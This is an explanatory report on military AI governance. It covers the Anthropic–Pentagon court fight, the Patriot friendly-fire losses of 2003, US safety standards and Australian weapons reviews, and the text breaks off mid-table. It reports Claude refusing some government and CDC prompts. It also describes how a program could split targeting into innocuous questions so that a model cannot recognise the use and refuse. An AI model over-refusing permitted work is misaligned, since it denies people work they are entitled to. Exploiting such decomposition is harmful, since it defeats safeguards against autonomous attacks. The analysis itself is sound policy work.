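The difference in wording helps explain why the courts disagreed. Lin held that Section 3252 deals with covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

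The Pentagon's evidence was thin. Michael set out its reasoning in a four-page memorandum, which he wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. Department rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but this assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The statute also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but Lin found only boilerplate statements on that point.

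The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 act more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The majority rejected the free speech claim. It noted that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years, yet the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations broke down (reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

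The judges also disagreed about motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that to "manipulate" a product requires no ill intent, so Anthropic's conduct qualifies. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the act at deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable would count as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade group alarmed by the decision, supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson's concern applies beyond Anthropic. The majority's reading could also cover a supplier of mapping software if the department objected to limits in its licence.

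Lin's ruling does not remove the designation under the 2018 act. MeriTalk reported after the April order that this designation blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

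### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon's main argument is about authority. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress makes the laws that bind them. Anthropic's managers are unelected, and an officer planning an operation can't work with a different list of permitted attacks for each software supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of a product it has sold to the military and that the military depends on. Thayer's think tank, the America First Policy Institute, is sympathetic to the administration, and he supported the government in the appeal.

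Anthropic's argument is partly about engineering. The company trains the models and sees how they fail, so it may know of weaknesses a buyer would discover only in use. Manufacturers often tell customers not to use a product for purposes it can't safely serve. A supplier may also decline a sale, and Anthropic offered to leave in an orderly way.

Anthropic based its case on principle as well as reliability. It told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and Amodei wrote that AI can in some cases undermine democratic values. These are legitimate reasons for a company to refuse business, but the Pentagon has no particular reason to defer to them. An objection of principle may also outlast a claim about reliability, which can go out of date as models improve. If Anthropic had published the tests behind its judgment, outsiders could tell how much of the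 prohibition depended on the state of the technology in early 2026.

Both sides' arguments relied on the unpredictability of AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Government lawyers made a similar argument in California in July, describing AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

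That is a fair reason for the military to worry about depending on a supplier it distrusts. It is also a good reason to keep such a model from choosing targets on its own, as Anthropic wanted to do. It applies to every large model the Pentagon might buy instead. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining difference was trust in the company.

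Much of this disagreement would disappear if the Pentagon bought from another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do. The lawsuits are about the additional penalties, and neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

### What other suppliers accepted

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June. The fact sheet does not give the terms. Hegseth's January policy required the "any lawful use" language in such contracts, so the companies presumably accepted some version of it, though they may have negotiated additional safeguards.

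OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his description isn't good evidence of what the safeguard did. A company could accept all lawful uses in a contract and still deliver a model with a technical safeguard that makes it refuse some requests. The Pentagon might then find the model less useful than it had expected from the contract.

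### NSPM-11's terms for suppliers

Three months after the break, the White House issued NSPM-11, which directs all the national security agencies to prevent companies and other outside bodies from disabling, degrading or modifying, without prior approval, any AI system that the forces depend on. It also calls for assurance, meaning evidence that a system in use is robust and that its users can steer and control it. Its terms for suppliers cover contract termination and limit waivers to one year, so an agency that wants a longer exception would have to justify it again.

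The rule on modification would have changed little about Claude Gov. According to the undisputed evidence before Lin, Anthropic could not access a model after delivery, and the Pentagon decided when to replace it with a new one. The rule matters more for services that run on a supplier's own computers, where the supplier can change the model or cut off a customer at any time.

It could also delay a safety fix. Suppose a supplier discovers that its newest model confuses ambulances with military lorries under certain lighting. The supplier can warn the Pentagon, but it can't withdraw or correct the model until someone in government agrees. There is a reasonable case for requiring that agreement, since a sudden withdrawal could leave troops without a system they need. The agencies will need an official who understands the warning and can approve urgent fixes within hours.

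A contract term forbidding autonomous attacks doesn't give the supplier the power to disable anything, so the ban on unapproved interference doesn't by itself prohibit such a term. The January "any lawful use" policy does. The memorandum makes that policy easier to enforce by directing agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors. With eight suppliers on the classified networks, the Pentagon can more easily do without one that refuses its terms than if it relied on a single company.

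### Enforcing a contract on a classified network

If Anthropic had kept its prohibition and a military unit had then connected Claude to armed drones and let it choose the targets, Anthropic would probably never have found out, because it can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitoring software cannot intervene. Lin described the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce by technical means.

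The government's account of the danger changed during the litigation. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates. By summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Anthropic could in principle do this, because each new version completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before use, but tests can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. Any supplier's model would have the same weakness, and the government offered no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with a model.

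Claude's training still applies on a classified network, so the model itself might refuse to select targets. Built-in restrictions of this kind concerned the D.C. Circuit. In the incident the government cited most often before Lin, the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

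Relying on the model to refuse is a weak defence against a determined engineer, because Claude can decline only what it recognises. A program could send Claude an image, ask which vehicles appear in it and whether any match a list, then use a few lines of ordinary code to decide whether to fire. A system in which an operator approves each attack would send the same questions, so Claude could not tell from them whether there was an operator.

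Anthropic could sue if it learned of a breach, but the evidence would probably be classified. It also supplied Claude largely through partners, so the broken agreement might be with another company. Judges would be reluctant to intervene in a war. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it contrasted the financial harm to one company with "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict. Anthropic's most practical remedy would be to withhold its next model. Models improve so quickly that this might matter within months, though the Pentagon could turn to another supplier.

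Even asking questions can be risky for a supplier. The overseas operation that the D.C. Circuit mentioned became an issue because an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in it while talking to another software vendor. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. Michael's memorandum still listed the questioning as worsening Anthropic's "hostile posture."

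The prohibition would therefore have depended mostly on the Pentagon's own staff. A contracting officer could copy it into a programme's requirements, and a lawyer who later saw a plan for autonomous attacks could point out that the licence did not allow them. Large organisations obey many contract terms that outsiders cannot check, because their employees expect audits and don't want to explain a breach. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove the two limits, which suggests its officials expected to have to follow them. It could have accepted the limits and let its inspector general check the risk scores that Claude Gov already records, without giving Anthropic access to operations. Nothing in Lin's account suggests either side proposed this.

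## Patriot: what testing missed before the 2003 friendly-fire deaths

Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic judged Claude's reliability, but they have a much fuller record on Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Patriot is the best documented older case of an automated weapon proving unreliable in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three airmen on board.

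Britain's board of inquiry explained the loss of the Tornado in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied Patriot's performance throughout the war, but only a summary of its report is public. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, gives the longer history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He had warned about Patriot's automatic mode 11 years before the losses.

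### How Patriot finds and attacks a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Eighteen countries operate the system, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. The radar detects an object, and software in the control station records its movements as a track. The software then classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

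Patriot classifies an object partly by how it flies and partly by identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted version, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. A reply shows an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply may only mean that its equipment has broken down.

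After launch, the control station can radio corrections to the missile, and the missile's own radar takes over near the target, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, but Hawley writes that the crew otherwise has few chances to influence an engagement in automatic mode. An engineer at the main contractor told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly jets and airliners also fly.

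Under Directive 3000.09, Patriot in automatic mode would count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It would probably be exempt from the senior review for the same reason as Phalanx, so ordinary testing matters a great deal for weapons of this kind.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Early studies had found the software "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to direct each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army kept relying on automatic mode despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, while reducing the training and experience of its crews.

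### The loss of the Tornado

In 2003 Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air defence role, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched. The missile hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator.

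The crew had followed its rules of engagement. The British board found that the criteria programmed into Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the mistake, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure. Ground crew had checked it before engine start and found it working. Some power failures didn't trigger a warning in the cockpit, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedures for an aircraft without IFF. Mode 1 was another way to identify the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes.

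The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's weapons or to false alarms. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew.

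### The loss of the F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody died.

After the Tornado incident, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby, so a battery could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody switched a launcher back to ready. About ten days after the first loss, interference between radars caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.

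The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired a PAC-3, a newer type of missile that destroys its target by colliding with it. The missile switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

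An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and suspected that the crew never knew for certain that it had fired at an aircraft. The standby setting gave a person the final decision before launch, but in this case the person made it without realising, or without remembering under pressure, that "ready" meant the system would fire.

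### At which stage each fault entered

| Fault | Where it entered | What people knew before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | Software requirements | Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for these missiles |
| Mode 4 IFF worked poorly | Equipment shared across the forces | Many training exercises had shown it |
| Automatic mode left the crew little influence | Design, adapted from Safeguard | The 1984 guidance advised against using it |
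| Neighbouring radars created false tracks | Design and testing | The fault was hard to foresee |
| The battery had no data link | Fielding | The equipment was still in transit |
| Crews had too little practice with false alarms | Training | Hawley had warned in 1992 about relying on automatic mode |

The fault in the first row matters most because testing caught it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software and military accidents, cites Paul Scharre's finding that testers had identified the risk, but nobody corrected it or included it in operator training. The public accounts do not identify an official who accepted the risk.

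Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces the problem to at least 1985, when the contractor Raytheon won a contract to modernise Patriot's software. Engineers built components to meet requirements for efficiency and performance, and left crews to cope with any remaining problems. Nobody tested whether crews could cope until development was nearly complete, when the basic design was too expensive to change. None of these accounts mentions a requirement limiting how often Patriot could misclassify a friendly aircraft.

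Patriot operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the phrase and that it had little effect on design or operations. Officials considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console.

The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the faults in Mode 4 had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. One likely reason is that no single programme could fix them. Half the equipment was on aircraft belonging to other services and countries, so Patriot's programme office could not change it.

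The false tracks are the clearest example of something testing missed. They appeared when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. In one initial operational test, testers had a single flight simulator and could examine only one battery at a time, which made such a fault hard to find.

### Nine enemy missiles among 41,000 friendly flights

During the 30-day campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken 1 friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have given 41 false warnings and 9 correct ones, so 82 per cent of its warnings would have been wrong. For most warnings to be correct, the error rate would have had to be below 9 in 41,000, or about 1 in 4,600.

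Having more fire units raises the risk further, because each one that detects an aircraft could misclassify it. The coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units. If every unit had detected every flight, there would have been 41,000 × 60, or 2.46 million, observations. With an error rate of *q* per observation and *N* independent observations, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, which is close to 1 − e^(−*qN*) when *q* is small. For an error rate of one in a million, that chance is 1 − e^(−2.46), or about 91 per cent.

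That is an upper estimate, since no battery could see the whole theatre. The errors are also not fully independent, because an aircraft with broken IFF equipment cannot reply to any battery it passes. But even if the average flight passed only three batteries, the error rate would have to be below about 1 in 1.2 million to keep the chance of even one mistake under 10 per cent. By the calculation used for the invented munition, showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million observations without an error. Testers could get that many observations only from simulation or recordings of ordinary air traffic.

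The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", counting eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But 2 of the 11 engagements by American batteries, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

The board thought that a largely automatic protocol would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the 2003 war. Brimstone's radar mode was similarly unsuited to Iraq.

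### How MIL-STD-882E rates a risk

MIL-STD-882 is the Pentagon's standard for system safety, which means finding and reducing hazards in equipment. The version in force in 2003, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000), required programmes to report any remaining risk to the appropriate authority for acceptance. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) added a method for software. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a September 2023 amendment to the 2012 version as the current text.

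Engineers rate the severity of the worst likely accident, then its probability, and read the risk level from a matrix. "Catastrophic" means a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million or more. "Marginal" and "negligible" cover lesser harm. The figures in the second column are the standard's examples, which programmes don't have to use.

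| Probability | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

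Shooting down a friendly aircraft is clearly catastrophic, but its probability depends on what the engineers count. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about 1 in 20,000, which makes the event remote and the risk serious. Two errors in 2.46 million possible observations would make it improbable and the risk medium, while two in 11 engagements would make it frequent and the risk high. The standard allows programmes to count by firings, flight hours or years of service, provided they document their choice. A programme office could therefore get a lower risk rating by choosing a different measure, without falsifying any data.

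Engineers can use historical data to estimate how often hardware will fail, but they cannot do this for a software function, so the standard treats probability as an unreliable guide for software. Instead, they rate how much control the software has and combine that rating with severity to decide how much checking the software needs.

| Software control category | What the software does | Checks required if an error could kill |
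|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no chance for anyone or anything to step in safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or shows information an operator must act on at once | Same as category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives a command that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | Same, but without analysis of the code |
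| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no action is needed to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | None |

Here, "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" refer to whether anything can stop an error in time, whereas Directive 3000.09 distinguishes them by who selects the target.

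Patriot's automatic mode belongs in category 1 or 2, depending on whether a minute is long enough for a crew to notice a mistake. The checks are the same for both categories. Semi-automatic mode also belongs in category 2, even though an operator has to authorise the shot, because category 3 assumes independent sources of information. The battery that shot down the Tornado had neither a data link nor Mode 1 codes, so an operator there who approved a launch would have relied on much the same evidence as the software.

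Analysing the code would probably not have prevented the Tornado's loss, because the software seems to have applied its criteria as written. The error was in the requirements. An analyst might have found it by comparing the criteria with a jet's normal descent into Ali Al Salem, and the operational testers apparently did find it.

If a programme skips the checks required for category 1 or 2 software that could kill, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the checks or prepare a formal assessment so that the official designated under a separate Pentagon instruction can accept a high risk. For serious and high risks, a representative of the weapon's users, at an equivalent level, must also agree. All this must happen before anyone is exposed to the hazard, so the file should name the person who accepted the risk, which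 the public record on Patriot does not do.

The standard also ranks remedies, from designing out the hazard as the best to procedures and training as the last. Programmes should avoid relying on training alone for hazards that could kill. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, the current text requires programmes to assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons in the same way.

None of this prevents an official from accepting a bad risk. The rule on user consent also has an important gap. When the Army fields an air defence weapon, the users' representative speaks for the forces that will operate it, but a misclassification most endangers aircrew, who may belong to another service or another country.

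### Does the way armed forces buy software cause accidents?

Ding presents his explanation as an alternative to two older theories. According to normal accidents theory, serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are very complex and leave little time to correct a small failure. According to high reliability theory, some organisations, such as nuclear submarine crews, avoid accidents through experience and constant attention to mistakes. Ding objects that people who apply these theories to military software examine only the period after the forces have the equipment.

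Ding largely blames the "waterfall" method of development. A programme settles its requirements, then designs, builds, tests and fields the software in that order, and users have little say until near the end. He argues that this produces confusing controls, leaves hazards undiscovered, and makes known hazards too expensive to fix.

Besides Patriot, he examines the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system had correct altitude data, but the crew reported that the climbing airliner was descending. The display did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An engineer who had served on similar ships in Vietnam had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. In the 2017 collision of the USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors, touch-screen steering confused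 the crew. The Navy had bought the system without consulting its own human-factors specialists.

He contrasts this with the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The Air Force's developers had built it with frequent feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded it, the developers made several fixes within 12 hours.

The Patriot's classification criteria, a known fault that nobody fixed, support Ding's argument well. The Tornado's broken IFF equipment and the communications gear in transit are weaker evidence, since a different way of buying software would hardly have changed either. His comparison is also small, and he acknowledges that the accidents had several overlapping causes, that Kabul was a single mission and that all his cases are American. The study includes no waterfall projects that stayed safe or iterative ones that failed, so it can't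 measure how much the waterfall method raises the risk.

Ding discussed the argument with Rick Landgraf in War on the Rocks' podcast *Machine Failing* (2025). Other work on Patriot emphasises different causes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, compares Army Patriot units with Navy Aegis crews as an example of automation bias caused by organisational policies and procedures. Hawley, one of Ding's main sources, also blames the waterfall method, but he calls the Patriot losses "normal accidents" too and wants Patriot units to behave more like high-reliability organisations. He evidently considers the three explanations compatible, and the table of faults suggests he is right.

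*The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) discusses how faster development makes it harder to test each new version in time.

### What changed after 2003

The US Air Force was the first to act after the F/A-18 loss, barring Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. As with Brimstone, the people running the war imposed the restriction. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot's shots.

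The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly approve each engagement. It serves the same purpose as the standby setting without its drawbacks. Trainers also began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But courses became only slightly longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became experts.

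The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to fix Mode 4, improve the links between air defence systems and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

Testers have also paid more attention to friendly aircraft and to crews. By 2005 they had concluded that evaluating a whole Patriot battalion requires simulators that load it with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The Army now tests major software upgrades with soldiers. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes one such trial that ran from May 2012 to January 2013 and ended with a second regression test, which checks that changes have not broken anything that used to work. After an earlier trial, the office's director concluded that Patriot required more expertise than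 the Army's training standard provided.

Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software. They were most common when a test departed from its script and the operators faced something they had never seen or trained for.

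## Australia: legal review at each stage of buying a weapon

A legal review would probably not have stopped Patriot. Armed forces may lawfully shoot down enemy aircraft and missiles, and the traditional review assumes that the people using a weapon will choose its targets properly. In automatic mode, Patriot's software did much of the choosing. Australia has published more than most countries about how lawyers should review such weapons, and it wants them to advise from early research until the weapon leaves service.

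### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) applies whenever a country studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The government must determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances" under the Protocol or any other international law that binds the country. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol.

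Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the depth of the review depends on the stage. The study stage begins when a government investigates a possible weapon itself or pays a company or university to do so. The review can be light then, because there may be little to examine. It usually becomes more intensive during development. A government that wants to buy a finished weapon must also review it, and can't simply rely on the manufacturer's or another country's opinion. At adoption, when the weapon enters service, a short review may be enough if the earlier ones were thorough.

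A company that develops a weapon with its own money has no duty under Article 36. In Buchan's view, the duty falls on the company's government once officials scrutinise the weapon, for example to decide on an export licence.

Article 36 also covers some software that American rules leave out. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and a method is a way of fighting, such as attacking with swarms of drones. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. One example, according to Buchan, is Israel's Lavender, software that marks suspected members of armed groups as possible targets for analysts to check. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not count. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general, so a targeting program could need a legal review in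 Australia but not in the United States.

### The questions a reviewer asks

Colonel Damian Copeland, then the Australian Defence Force's director of operations and international law, set out the usual four steps of a legal review in *A Functional Approach* (2024), published by the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute. The reviewer first decides whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare that needs a review. The reviewer then looks for specific bans, such as the one in the chemical weapons treaty. The third step is to apply the two general prohibitions, on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and on weapons with indiscriminate effects. Finally, the government may add its own policy limits.

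The reviewer judges the weapon's "normal or expected use". A rifle passes even though a soldier could use it to murder a prisoner, because that would be misuse.

Lawyers disagree about whether a legal review should also test a weapon against the Martens clause, a treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. If the clause were a separate test, a weapon that selected human targets by itself might well fail it. Buchan thinks state practice doesn't support that reading, and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules.

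The four steps mostly leave out the targeting rules, which require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions to reduce that harm. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use a heavy machine gun to show why this matters. When a soldier fires the gun, the reviewer can leave the targeting rules to the soldier and the commander. If software fires the same gun to defend a position, the reviewer must ask whether the software can tell a fighter from a civilian and recognise someone who is surrendering.

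### Conditions on use

A review can find a weapon lawful, unlawful, or lawful with restrictions. Australia's 2024 review guide, quoted by Buchan, lets a reviewer approve a weapon as "generally lawful" subject to listed "employment considerations". For a weapon that uses AI, a reviewer might allow only defensive use, limit the weapon to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout its deployment. If none of these restrictions is technically possible or sufficient, the reviewer may conclude that the armed forces can't lawfully use the weapon.

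In an example from Sanders and Copeland, a drone can identify a military target to the required standard from 300 metres in clear air but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud, so the reviewer would restrict its use accordingly. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed on firm ground in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Commanders would get a checklist based on those results.

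Such conditions work only if the operator or the drone can apply them. An operator watching a video feed may be able to see that smoke has drifted over a target, but a drone that has lost its radio link has to assess the smoke without the operator. Engineers would then have to build the 30-metre limit into the software, and testers would have to check that the drone can measure smoke. If the reviewer asks for this after the company has finished the drone, the drone may need a new sensor.

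### Who reviews weapons in Australia

Military legal officers conduct the reviews using an internal guide, which Australia revised in 2024. The first part defines terms and responsibilities, the second explains the traditional review steps, and the third covers new technology, including autonomous weapons.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) requires project staff to seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" when they study, develop, acquire or adopt AI in a weapon. The lawyers then advise whether the weapon needs an Article 36 review, and at which stage or stages. Asking early gives the lawyers a chance to request test data while the contract is still open, though it doesn't guarantee an early review.

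The policy also makes a named official, the Accountable Officer, responsible for each AI system at each stage. When a system moves from purchase into service, for example, one officer documents the transfer of responsibility to the next, but must first record and accept the system's risks and limitations and tell the successor about them.

The Accountable Officer is also responsible for human control, and has to make sure that the system has an appropriate "control model". This might be an operator who approves each action, an operator who supervises, or machines that work with other machines. The policy doesn't require an operator to approve each attack.

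It is less clear who can refuse a weapon. In *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025), the Australian Government promises not to deploy anything it can't use lawfully, so an adverse legal opinion ought to stop a weapon. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if a lawyer and an Accountable Officer disagree about how much risk of error the law allows.

### The System of Control

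In 2019 Australia submitted the paper *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems* to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Australia argued that people control a weapon through many decisions over its life, not only when it attacks. Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, illustrates this with an ordinary rifle. A government decides to buy it, testers check how it performs, lawyers confirm that it is lawful, instructors train the soldier, and commanders set rules for when the soldier may fire.

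The system has nine stages, from the government's strategic priorities to the weapon's use and an evaluation afterwards. The table shows the main controls and how each might apply to the hypothetical munition that hunts tanks inside a marked area.

| Control | Who or what sets it | Possible effect on the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic guidance | Government reviews, white papers and AI strategies | Allows autonomous attacks on vehicles but not on people |
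| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Engineers and testers | Shows how often it mistakes a bus for a tank |
| Legal review before entry into service | Military lawyers | Bars its use in towns |
| Rules of engagement and targeting directives | Commanders of the operation | Limit the area and the hours of use |
| After-action evaluation | The units involved and their headquarters | Sends errors back to those responsible for earlier stages |

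Under this approach, a weapon could lawfully kill without human involvement after its launch if the earlier controls were good enough. A commander who cannot judge in advance how many civilians will be near a target could have the weapon programmed not to strike in those conditions. Australia didn't join the forty-two states that called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, although Sanders presents the System of Control as one way of achieving it.

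Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer, thinks the system is useful but incomplete. Sanders argues that it largely describes what a modern military already does, so officials can easily comply without examining the problems specific to autonomy. When many people share control, each may also assume that someone else has dealt with the law. The 2026 policy addresses part of this criticism by naming an Accountable Officer for each stage.

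Her other criticism still applies. The system doesn't settle how well a machine must perform before it may take over a legal judgment, or which judgments must stay with people. Testers can measure how often the munition mistakes a bus for a tank, but a lawyer needs to know what error rate the government considers lawful, and Australia has not published one.

### The MQ-28 Ghost Bat

The MQ-28 Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet, nearly 12 metres long, that Boeing Australia developed with the Royal Australian Air Force to fly alongside crewed aircraft. Its early versions carried sensors but no weapons. On 8 December 2025 a Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile.

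According to Boeing, the crew of an F/A-18F fighter found and tracked the target and shared the data with the Ghost Bat and an E-7A, a crewed radar aircraft. The Ghost Bat moved into position, got permission from the E-7A to attack, and fired.

| Stage | Publicly known | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
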